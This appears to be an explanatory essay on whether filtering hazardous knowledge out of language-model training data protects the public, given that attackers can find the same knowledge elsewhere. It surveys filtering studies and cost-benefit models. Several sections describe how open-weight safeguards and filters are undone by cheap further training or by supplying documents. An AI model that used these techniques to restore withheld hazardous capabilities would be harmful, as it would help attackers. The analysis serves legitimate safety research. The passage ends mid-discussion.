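# If defenders can find filtered knowledge elsewhere, so can attackers: the marginal-benefit argument against hazard filtering

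## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Hazard filtering means removing text about a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons or computer hacking, from a language model's training data. The aim is a model that cannot help people cause harm because it lacks the relevant knowledge. The marginal-benefit argument against filtering is that if people who need this knowledge for good purposes can get it elsewhere, so can people with bad purposes, and filtering therefore protects the public less than it seems to.

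A language model is a program that predicts text. Pretraining, the main phase of its training, adjusts billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) to improve its predictions on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web. The model's knowledge comes from those documents and is stored in the weights. Nobody selects the facts individually, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), who tested filtering at the AI company Anthropic, note that text on this scale includes information that could be dangerous if misused. If a fact never appears in the pretraining text, the model can generally state it only if someone trains it on that fact later or supplies the fact in the conversation, as Ball and Hackemann explain in *Position* (2026). Supplying documents or search results for the model to read while it answers is called retrieval.

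The filter can be fairly simple. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed public study of the method, used a list of telltale terms to flag documents and a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to review the flagged ones. The harder problem is that much hazardous knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both protective and harmful applications. A clinician wants to know how fast a toxin acts and what symptoms it causes in order to recognise and treat a poisoning, and a would-be poisoner may want the same facts. Defenders, such as the clinician, need hazardous knowledge to prevent, detect, treat or respond to harm. Attackers, such as the poisoner, want it in order to cause harm, and they range from untrained individuals to states.

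Filtering matters most for open-weight models. CFG's *Beyond the binary* defines weights as the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves. A developer who publishes them lets anyone download the model, run it privately and modify it. A company that keeps the weights and offers the model as a service can watch for misuse, block a request or close an account. It can also train the model to refuse requests, but this leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's plain-language account of the study it led, warns that users of open weights can remove such safeguards with a little further training, sometimes by accident. If filtering kept the model from learning about a toxin, removing the refusals won't reveal that knowledge.

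Developers of leading models now filter hazardous knowledge from training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, while keeping general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot is already applying a comparative standard, since it judges the model by what it would add to existing capabilities.

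### The exchange in three moves

Critics of filtering first argue that it makes models less useful to defenders. The clinician who asks a filtered model about the toxin gets a vague or wrong answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review of the field, describes a trade-off between safety and usefulness, with coding as its example of a skill that is valuable for legitimate work but also helps hackers. The same tension appears in Moonshot's announcement. The company says open-weight models improve security by helping more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but it made this case for a model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws it had deliberately reduced.

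Supporters answer that defenders have substitutes (other sources of the knowledge the filtered model lacks). The clinician can open a toxicology handbook, run a search, or call a poisons centre. Some researchers would build a substitute. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a filtered model for the general public and a fully capable one for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company offering a model as a service could connect it to databases of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users.

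The third step applies the same answer to the poisoner, who can also open the handbook and run the search. If those sources make up for what the filter withholds from the clinician, they would seem to do the same for the poisoner, and then it is unclear what the filter has prevented. This argument applies only to substitutes that are open to everybody. A database for trusted clinicians excludes the poisoner by design, and a poisons centre may well ask why the caller wants to know.

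### The argument in numbered form

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Hazard filtering protects people only so far as it leaves attackers less able to cause harm than an unfiltered model would have left them.
2. Defenders can use substitutes to replace what a filtered model lacks.
3. Attackers can reach the same substitutes. (Testable: are the substitutes shared?)
4. For an attacker's purposes, those substitutes are about as good as the unfiltered model. (Testable: are they as good?)
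5. Attackers who cannot get the knowledge from the model will go and use the substitutes. (Testable: will people use them?)

The argument's conclusion is that filtering leaves attackers nearly as able to cause harm as they would be without it, so it protects people less than it seems to.

Premise 1 only defines protection. Premise 2 is the supporters' own reply, which the critic borrows. The argument therefore seems to rely only on what the other side has already granted, which gives it much of its appeal in debate. But premises 3 to 5 do not follow from premise 2, and each needs evidence about attackers. A handbook that is good enough for a clinician, who has the training to interpret it and a professional reason to persist, may be of little use to a poisoner who has neither.

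A user's fallback is the best option that remains once the model is filtered, and the options include having the filtered model read documents that the user has found. The gap is how much better an unfiltered model serves the user than that fallback does. Premises 3, 4 and 5 together amount to the claim that the attacker's gap is small.

The gap could be larger than a critic supposes for at least two reasons. The first is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to write down and that people usually learn by doing or from a teacher. A handbook contains little of it, so if a model could supply some, the handbook would not be an equal replacement and premise 4 would weaken. The second is friction, meaning the time, effort and skill it takes to get information that nobody is blocking. Friction bears on premise 5 because somebody may give up before using a source that is open to everyone.

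Experiments usually measure uplift instead of the gap. Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it, and its size depends on the baseline, the set of tools and sources that the comparison allows. For example, a chatbot may help a poisoner much more than having no sources at all, but only a little more than a library would. Writers on AI policy use the term marginal risk for the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and sources already make possible. An unfiltered model might give a large uplift over a search engine while the gap stayed small, because a filtered model reading the search results would help nearly as much.

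### Who has made it

The argument predates the current practice of filtering and was first used in a dispute over whether developers should publish the weights of powerful models. The anonymous blogger 1a3orn set out a careful early version in *Propaganda or science* (2023), an essay that a number of AI researchers shared, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. The essay's "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that a model can provide information that people cannot also easily get from sources such as the internet, textbooks and videos. Under this principle, a model does not contribute to the danger if people could use another source with only a little inconvenience. 1a3orn gives the example of gunpowder, which an encyclopedia explains well enough.

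A second principle, the "Blocker Principle", requires evidence that lack of information is what holds attackers back. 1a3orn suggests that the main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably getting refined uranium, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks. If knowledge were only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model could remove only that 0.1%. This is a separate reason to doubt that filtering achieves much, since it would hold even if attackers had no other source for the filtered knowledge.

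1a3orn then checked the biological-risk citations in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and found that the experimental evidence came from one study. Students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemic pathogens and got a good deal of relevant information, but no comparison group tried the same task with a search engine. A follow-up study by some of the same researchers also lacked this comparison. The criticism is fair, and one of the follow-up's authors accepted parts of it in the comments under the essay.

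This supports a narrower claim than premise 4, however. A study without a comparison group cannot show that a model beats a search engine or that the two are equal. 1a3orn's evidence that the information was easy to find was "a handful of Google searches" by somebody who evidently searches well. One reader objected that a person who wants a custom web application could spend hours learning from free material online, or could simply ask ChatGPT to write it. On that view, premise 4 confuses public information with usable help.

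1a3orn's essay does not attack filtering. 1a3orn even remarks, a little mischievously, that if extra training on virology papers adds as little as the follow-up study's researchers had come to say, then models with the biotechnology taken out should be safe to publish. Applied consistently, though, the Principle of Substitution also applies to filters. 1a3orn asks whether an introduction to biotechnology from a model without safeguards would speed up weapons work compared with a safeguarded model plus full access to virology texts, or whether the difference would be "a fifteen-minute bump". If "safeguarded" is replaced with "filtered", this becomes the question of the attacker's gap.

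Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, brought the argument to a far larger audience in July 2024 with his letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that models learn from information already on the internet, so anyone considering their harms should start by asking whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly retrieve from Google or other search results. He had a stake in the argument, since the letter defended Meta's decision to publish the weights of its Llama models, and he gave no measurements for the comparison.

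Still, Zuckerberg's remark about where models get their knowledge supports premise 3 rather well. A filter can remove only text that the developer collected, and most of that text is on the public web, where the poisoner can look for it too. The remark supports premise 4 much less, because a model can gather and explain material scattered over a hundred pages. A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he acknowledged the company might have to be careful about what it open-sources, given the risks of superintelligence. That worry was about future systems, so it doesn't undermine the comparison with search for ordinary facts such as the toxin's properties.

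The most telling version of the argument comes from people who build filters. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked the removed biology knowledge but could still use it when a document supplied it. A footnote offers the reassurance that where an attacker can give the model a search tool, the model is "likely to offer limited uplift", because a person could use the same tool directly. But if a poisoner who has found the right page of the handbook gains little from a model that reads it back, the poisoner also loses little when a model cannot recite that page from memory. To the extent that the reassurance holds, it therefore also shrinks the benefit of the filter. The next footnote proposes dual-use databases for trusted users, so the second and third moves of the exchange appear in consecutive footnotes.

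Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, has since withdrawn the reassurance. In autumn 2026, *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (2026) quoted the footnote and called it a failure of foresight, shaped too much by the chatbots of summer 2025. O'Brien knows how to code and could look anything up, yet reports "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run experiments around the clock. This is one expert's experience in software, and it may not carry over to poisons or pathogens. It is evidence against the simplest form of premise 4, in which the substitute is a person with a search engine. It is weaker support for filtering than it may seem, because a filtered model can also work with material that somebody finds for it. O'Brien concludes that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe.

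### Two neighbouring arguments

Critics often combine the marginal-benefit argument with two others that need different evidence. The first is that filtering does not work technically. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that it is hard to be sure a filter has caught every harmful document in such a large collection. Attackers can also train an open-weight model further on the missing material. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures, according to AsiaOne. A technical critic will ask why the drop was so small, while a critic making the marginal-benefit argument will ask what an attacker could use to make up the missing 9.5 points, and would ask the same if the filtered score were zero. A perfect filter would answer the technical objection, but attackers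 could still find the filtered knowledge elsewhere.

The other argument is that withholding knowledge is wrong in itself, or gives too much power to whoever decides what to withhold. Ball and Hackemann develop the concern about power. They do not want alignment research to stop, but they point out that its techniques can serve any purpose, and they cite reporting that Chinese companies filter politically "problematic" information out of training data. Someone with this concern could object to a filter even if it stopped every attacker.

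The censorship objection is also in tension with the marginal-benefit argument, because it is stronger the more a filter withholds from readers, and proponents of the marginal-benefit argument claim that a filter withholds little. A critic can hold both by applying them to different cases. The censorship objection is stronger where a government also controls the newspapers and search engines, since a reader looking for a suppressed piece of history may have no other source. The marginal-benefit argument is stronger in a country with open libraries, where a poisoner can look up a toxin in several other places.

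## If attackers and defenders can both look elsewhere, is filtering pointless?

If a poisoner can look up the filtered information in a toxicology handbook as easily as a clinician can, filtering protects the public less than its supporters hoped, but it also hinders the clinician less. Whether filtering is still worthwhile depends on what each of them would do with the information and on what the filter itself costs.

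### Gains and losses in one formula

A small model, made up here for illustration, keeps the two sides apart:

- Protection gained = (attack attempts × harm per success) × attackers' gap
- Defensive loss = (defensive uses × benefit per success) × defenders' gap
- Net value of filtering = protection gained − defensive loss − C

In this model, a gap is the difference between two chances of success. If poisoners would succeed in 30% of their attempts with an unfiltered model and 20% with their fallback, the attackers' gap is 0.1, and a filter prevents one success in every ten attempts. The defenders' gap is the same difference in clinicians' chances of identifying a poison in time. C is a fixed penalty for the computing time spent sorting the training text and the harmless science that the filter removes by mistake.

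A is the first bracketed product and D is the second. A may be large because attacks are common, as in computer crime, or because a single success would be catastrophic, as with an engineered pandemic. D may be large because thousands of clinicians consult a model every day. A, D and C must all be in the same unit, such as lives or money. Substitutes change only the gap terms in the formula. For example, a new toxicology library doesn't make more people want to poison others, but it narrows the advantage of a model that has memorised toxicology.

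The attack side of the formula is conventional. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the expected number of attempts by the damage per success and by the chance of success, which it averages over how long attackers are willing to work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three factors to put different companies' danger thresholds on a common scale. Neither calculation includes benefits to defenders. That is reasonable for measuring danger, but judging whether a filter is worth having requires counting those benefits too.

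### When both gaps are equal

If the common gap is g, the protection gained is g × A and the defensive loss is g × D, so the net value is g × (A − D) − C. The table uses A = 100, D = 40 and C = 3, and its last column swaps the values of A and D.

| Gap g | Protection gained | Defensive loss | Net value | Net value if A = 40, D = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 27 | −33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4 | 3 | −9 |
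| 0.05 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −6 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −4.2 |

A better handbook moves everyone down the table. Protection and loss shrink together, and protection stays at two and a half times the loss in every row. Before subtracting C, the net value is therefore positive at any gap above zero, and substitutes affect only its size. Subtracting C makes the net value negative when the gap is below 0.05, the point at which g × (A − D) equals 3.

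If A and D are swapped, filtering does harm in every row, and better substitutes make it less harmful. Either way, the net value approaches −3 as the gap approaches zero. If the substitutes are perfect, filtering is pointless because the developer has spent C and changed nothing for anyone.

This limits what each side can claim. A supporter of filtering might start from a gap of 0.5, note that clinicians have a good handbook, and cut the defensive loss from 20 to 4 while leaving the protection at 50, which gives a net value of 43. But if the poisoner has the handbook too, the protection falls to 10 and the correct net value is 3. A critic can make the reverse mistake by cutting the protection to 10 but leaving the loss at 20, which gives −13.

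A critic also can't infer from substitutes alone that filtering does net harm. The critic needs evidence that D exceeds A, that defenders have the larger gap, or that C outweighs whatever protection remains. A critic who thinks D exceeds A has some reason to play down substitutes, because they reduce the damage a filter does. The marginal-benefit argument is strongest against supporters who think A is much larger than D, and even then it shows only that filtering gives less protection than they thought.

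Filtering is worthwhile only if A exceeds D by enough to cover C or if the gaps differ. Unequal gaps can make a filter worthwhile even when defensive uses matter more overall. With A = 40 and D = 100, protection outweighs the defensive loss once the attackers' gap is more than two and a half times the defenders'. If clinicians have colleagues to ask and poisoners do not, the gaps might be 0.05 for clinicians and 0.3 for poisoners, and the net value would be 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. Unequal gaps can also make filtering a net loss when A exceeds D. With the original A = 100 and D = 40, an attackers' gap of 0.05 and a defenders' gap of 0.3 would give 5 − 12 − 3 = −10.

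Scholars of disclosure required the same even-handedness before anyone applied it to filters. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. One factor they consider for both sides is "counterfactual possession", which means that someone would get the knowledge even without publication. They warn against judging by the most capable attackers alone, since a state may need no help from a published paper even when many weaker groups do. In the formula, this means calculating A × gap for each kind of attacker and adding the results, because an average could hide a group with a large gap.

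*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the rule to publishing AI models. If either side would probably have the knowledge anyway, publication changes that side's activity less. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures into four categories by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Disclosures in the "Public Domain" category help neither side much, which corresponds to the bottom of the table, where g is close to zero.

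The sign depends on A and D, which are very hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's annual damage from cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. A tenfold range in A would outweigh everything else in the example. If A could be anywhere from 20 to 200, with D at 40 and both gaps at 0.1, the net value would range from −5 to 13.

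Treating C as fixed is also a simplification. The computing bill stays the same however good the handbook is, but textbooks also contain some of the harmless science that a filter removes by mistake, so better substitutes would lower that part of C. Filtering would then stop being worthwhile at a somewhat smaller gap than 0.05.

### The comparison that matters

To measure the attackers' gap, a researcher would compare two groups attempting the same task. Both would have the internet, but one would have an unfiltered model and the other a filtered one. The second group needs a model too, because a filtered model can still plan, write code, translate and explain documents.

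*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. In three of them, the comparison group had only the internet, and none of the four included a group with a filtered model. This design suits the researchers' question, which was whether AI adds to existing danger. But anyone who uses the results to estimate a filter's value is assuming that the filter removes all the help the model gives.

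To illustrate the error, suppose 40% of attempts succeed with an unfiltered model and the internet, 35% with a filtered model and the internet, and 25% with the internet alone. The unfiltered model's uplift over the internet alone is 15 percentage points, but the gap between the two models is only 5, because the filtered model still provides the other 10 points of uplift. With A = 100, a reader of the usual trial would expect the filter to provide 15 units of protection, but it would provide only 5.

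If people with a filtered model do at least as well as people with only the internet, the gap cannot be larger than the uplift. A trial that compares an unfiltered model with the internet alone therefore gives only an upper bound on the protection that filtering provides. A low bound is useful, since filtering can prevent almost nothing if the unfiltered model adds almost nothing to the internet. When uplift is high, the gap could be anywhere from zero to that figure.

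Even this upper bound can be too low. A novice who trusts a filtered model's wrong answers might do worse than with a search engine, and the filter would then protect by more than the trial suggested. It would mislead a trusting junior doctor in the same way. A small trial can also miss a real difference. One of the studies that Peppin and colleagues list had 45 participants, and a group that small can show no statistically significant difference even when a real one exists, so the safe upper bound is the top of the confidence interval.

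A trial also fixes the number of people who try. Clymer and colleagues make the same assumption, while Anterola and colleagues let AI raise the number of attempts as well as the success rate. Suppose 100 people would attempt an attack with the unfiltered model, and 40% would succeed. If the filter discourages 40 of them and 35% of the rest succeed, successes fall from 40 to 21. The filter then prevents 19 successful attacks, more than the supposed maximum of 15. The upper bound applies to protection per attempt, and to total protection only if filtering discourages nobody.

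Researchers also need to report the result as a difference. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both double the chance of success, but the first adds 0.01 and the second adds 0.4. With A = 100, those increases add 1 and 40 units of harm.

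Existing methods need little change to measure how much protection filtering adds. Clymer and colleagues define uplift as the risk with a safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant. A developer could calculate uplift for an unfiltered model and a filtered one, then subtract the second result from the first. The risk with no assistant would cancel out, leaving the protection gained from filtering. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise allow researchers to measure marginal risk against baselines other than existing technology, including hypothetical ones. A filtered version of the same model could be one such baseline.

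Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their framework has no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risks. To measure the marginal benefit, somebody would have to run the matching trial with clinicians, giving half of them an unfiltered model and the other half a filtered model and the handbook.

### When the two sides affect each other

The formula adds up gains and losses as if attackers and defenders did not interact. Published models of disclosure and release drop that assumption in different ways, and some strengthen the critic's case.

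*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), which studies whether a company should publish a model's weights, comes closest to the formula. It assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at its own average rate, λ, so the chance that a group still lacks one after time t is e^(−λt). If the capability has usefulness q to that group, publication adds q × e^(−λt) to what the group could expect to have anyway. This product corresponds to the gap in the formula. When both groups have the same λ and the same q, publication adds the same amount to each at every date, and the comparison depends on how much harm or good each does with it.

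Commey's worked cases show how much unequal rates can change the result. If attackers take five years on average to find a substitute and defenders take eight months, about 82% of attackers and 22% of defenders still lack one after a year. Attackers then gain 3.7 times as much from publication as defenders do. The result also depends on how useful the capability is to each side. In another case, attackers take six months on average and defenders take two years, but attackers still gain slightly more (0.68 against 0.61) because the capability is five times as useful to them.

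Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an equivalent model. Withholding the model doesn't hinder that state and may deprive defenders of a tool, so it is justified only if it prevents enough misuse by casual attackers or avoids some irreversible loss. The critic's conclusion does follow in this case, because there is a gap for defenders but not for this attacker.

Two of Commey's assumptions fit the filtering dispute poorly. The first is that a substitute is either adequate or useless, but a handbook can be half as good as a model. The second is that each group finds its substitute independently, but the critic argues that both use the same handbook. Independence doesn't affect the average amounts above, but it matters in Commey's fuller model, where harm grows more than proportionally as attackers get further ahead of defenders. A source that reaches both groups on the same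 day leaves neither ahead for long.

*Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010) examines an older form of the problem, whether a government should release information that could help terrorists. Shapiro and Siegel argue that officials who ask only whether disclosure is dangerous consider "only one half of the equation". In their model, the government and the terrorists both search for weak points, and releasing general information speeds up both searches. As the government gets better at searching relative to the terrorists, release becomes attractive under a wider range of conditions.

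*Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008) proves that releasing information about a particular target is worthwhile when the terrorists are likely enough to know it already. In the simplest case, suppose release would reduce the expected loss from an attack from 10 to 6, because people would defend the site better, but would also ensure that the terrorists knew about it. Release is worthwhile if the chance that they already knew is above 60%. This is a respectable form of the marginal-benefit argument, but it does not apply when defenders could find the same information themselves, because they would then gain nothing from release.

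The search game also shows a weakness in the simple formula. In the game, an attack succeeds only against an undefended target, so the share of attacks that get through is the share attackers can carry out multiplied by the share of targets left undefended. Suppose that attackers using their fallbacks can carry out 20% of attacks, and defenders using theirs have protected half of the targets. Then 10% of attacks get through. If an unfiltered model raises both figures by ten percentage points, 30% × 40% = 12% get through, so the filter prevents some harm. Now suppose that attackers could already carry out 60% of attacks. The share getting through is 30% with the filter and 70% × 40% = 28% without it, so the filter does harm, even though both gaps are still ten percentage points.

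When attackers already do well without the model, extra coverage for defenders can be worth more than extra skill for attackers. Good substitutes can therefore change whether filtering helps or harms overall, if defence works by blocking attacks. This is the critic's best reply, but it requires evidence of how well each side does with its substitutes, as well as evidence that the substitutes exist.

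For software flaws, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a conclusion less favourable to critics of filtering. In its game, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. AI speeds up most of these steps for both sides but does not make users install updates sooner, so giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender and can leave them worse off. In the terms used above, A would exceed D for this kind of knowledge, and an equal reduction for both sides would have some value.

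The best policy in the game is to give defenders the model first, which deliberately makes the gaps unequal. Landolt and colleagues point to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws before the model's public release. The reliability of their general result depends on its inputs, some of which came from a panel of language models that estimated how much AI speeds up each step.

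Shevlane and Dafoe were more optimistic about software in 2020, arguing that disclosing flaws often favours defence because patches are usually easy to write and reach users automatically. Landolt and colleagues describe installation as slow and costly, and report that attackers can now turn a patch into an exploit within hours. One paper concerns disclosing a single flaw and the other concerns releasing a tool for finding many. But their disagreement about patching bears directly on whether A exceeds D, and counting the handbooks available to each side would not resolve it.

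## How much does filtering remove, and does web search put it back?

Most filtering experiments test what a model can answer from memory, while the gap is between two models whose users can also look things up. The memory tests still matter to the marginal-benefit argument, because a filter that removes little knowledge can't protect much. But a filter that removes a lot of knowledge may still leave only a small gap if web search brings most of it back.

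### Building a filter

O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models along with *Deep Ignorance*, so outsiders can follow each step. As a stand-in for weapons knowledge, they targeted the biology behind WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts designed the questions to be harmless but to track dangerous knowledge.

The first step was a keyword search. A language model listed the characteristic terms of 24,453 documents on the subject, and a program then looked for those terms in every document of the training collection. About 92% of documents passed without further checks because they contained fewer than two of the terms. Matching words takes little compute but is imprecise, since a word like "pathogen" also appears in articles about washing lettuce.

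A classifier can return such articles to the training set. The team trained one on about 198,000 labelled examples and used it to score the flagged documents, discarding those above a threshold and keeping the rest. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computing as training the model, so this part of C is small.

The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or word fragments). The final phase of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, used more instructional and specialist material. The team trained one model on the unfiltered collection. For a second, it used a "strong filter", which removed every document flagged by keywords, without consulting the classifier. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase and 9.4% in the final phase. For a third, it used a "weak filter", which relied on keywords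 alone in the main phase but added the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The team repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered models trained on the same number of tokens.

The strong filter discarded about one document in twelve. Many of these were probably harmless, because the team preferred removing too much to removing too little.

### What the models lost

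Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing randomly among the four options. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare the options.

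| Filter | Biology, options side by side | Biology, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The margin over guessing is more informative than the raw score. When the models saw the answer options side by side, the unfiltered model scored 18.0 points above chance and the weakly filtered model 9.0, so the weak filter removed half the margin. When the models rated each answer separately, the weak filter cut the margin by 84%, from 11.3 points to 1.8, and the strong filter eliminated it. Some of the margin that remains on the first test may reflect skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

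The weak filter did almost no harm to the model's general performance. The score on MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, barely changed, and the average over four general tests rose from 56.1% to 57.9%.

These models were small, and weaker than good public models of the same size. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions. The questions also test facts, and an attacker needs to do more than recall them. The experiment shows that a filter can remove textbook knowledge fairly cleanly, but we can't infer from a halved score that the chance of harm also halved.

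Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced harmful capability by 33%. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell only 2.9 points, from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the margin over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

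Both descriptions are correct, but the unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to lose. The researchers also chose a filter threshold at which they saw no significant drop in scores on harmless tests, including school and university chemistry and biology. They did not test whether further training or text supplied in the conversation would restore the removed knowledge.

The researchers tried several classifiers, and a large language model working from written instructions was the best at sorting sample documents. But when they added it as a second check behind a smaller classifier, the model they trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained with no filter. They suspect that the sample documents, which other models had written, differed too much from real web text. A developer who reports only how accurately a classifier sorts documents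 has therefore not shown that the filter works.

### Finer filters and larger models

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports a method that removes individual tokens and leaves the rest of the page. The researchers used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve biology, a neighbouring subject. When both methods reduced medical ability by the same amount, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did.

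They measured the effect in computing power. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tried, an unfiltered model could match the token-filtered one at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, and the document-filtered one with about 1/30. Both gaps widened as the models got larger. On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance, and one of them described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

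This trend counts against the worry that a larger model will infer whatever the filter took out. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for non-viral proteins.

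Most of that average effect came from a single family of viruses, though, and for some other families the filter made almost no difference. A developer who wants to know whether a filter protects against a particular danger would have to test it on that danger.

All of these models are also much smaller than the leading ones. The trend may continue at larger sizes, but models that can reason at length might work out missing facts that a model of 1.8 billion parameters cannot. The experiments also don't let the models look anything up, so a growing difference in what they remember need not mean a growing difference in what they can do with web search.

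### Training the knowledge back in

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether further training could undo the filter by running 10,000 steps of it on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Their filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the target biology, but it quickly weakened the other safeguards.

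Maiwald and colleagues interpret the same result less favourably, estimating that someone with suitable data could undo the effect of the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 in computing time. In their own experiment, restoring the largest protein model's performance on viral proteins cost at most about $80.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much. They expect the data to be the harder part, noting that the WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce. A collection of dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, because recognising what belongs in it takes expertise. It is not known how good the collection has to be.

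A newer method increases the computation needed to recover filtered knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of the discarded documents as negative examples, interrupting normal training at intervals to make the model worse at predicting them. Medical knowledge again stood in for hazardous knowledge. At about one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed 20 times as much further training to match an unfiltered model on medical text as a model trained with filtering alone. The factor was three at 113 million parameters, so this advantage also grew with model size.

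The absolute amounts are small, at 2.09 million tokens with the new method and 0.10 million with filtering alone. Neither figure is comparable with the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which is probably easier to restore than the ability to answer questions about particular facts. Their result still shows that quoting a multiple without the quantity it multiplies can mislead.

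For the marginal-benefit argument, the data needed to retrain a filtered model matters more than the price of computing. An attacker who has collected thousands of relevant documents already has the knowledge in writing. Retraining helps only if the attacker cannot find or understand the right passage, and it is easier to get that help by giving the documents to the filtered model and asking it questions.

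### Letting the model read the answer

O'Brien and colleagues tested this directly. They took 1,000 abstracts from the biology documents they had used to define the target, and had a language model write a multiple-choice question about each one. They told it to write questions that an expert could answer unaided, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models being tested then answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the relevant abstract provided.

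Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract. The filter had removed facts but left reading comprehension intact. Only circuit breaking, extra training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, made the models worse at using the abstract. None of the defences withstood further training combined with supplied text.

This is good evidence for the critic on simple lookups, such as a toxin's properties. But each question depended on one short text, which the researchers had already found and given to the model, and the answer was easy to find in it. A person planning something complicated has to know what to look for, choose between sources that disagree and notice when a step is missing. The filtered model lacks the background knowledge that helps with all of this.

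A small gap in accuracy on single facts can grow or shrink over a long task. As an invented example, suppose a task depends on ten separate facts, and a single error ruins it. If an unfiltered model gets each fact right 99% of the time and a filtered model with search does so 95% of the time, their chances of getting all ten right are about 90% and 60%, so a 4-point gap per fact becomes a 30-point gap on the task. If the rates per fact are instead 74% and 70%, the chances are about 5% and 3%, and the gap shrinks to 2 points. Models that check their work and try again would also do better than this arithmetic suggests. We therefore can't infer from the retrieval test whether the gap on long tasks is large or small.

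*Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the closest published test with real search tools. It studied unlearning instead of filtering, so the models had already learned the knowledge before the researchers tried to erase it. That knowledge concerned public figures and copyrighted books, not hazards. The researchers scored how much of the correct answer appeared in each model's reply, first from memory and then with tools such as web search.

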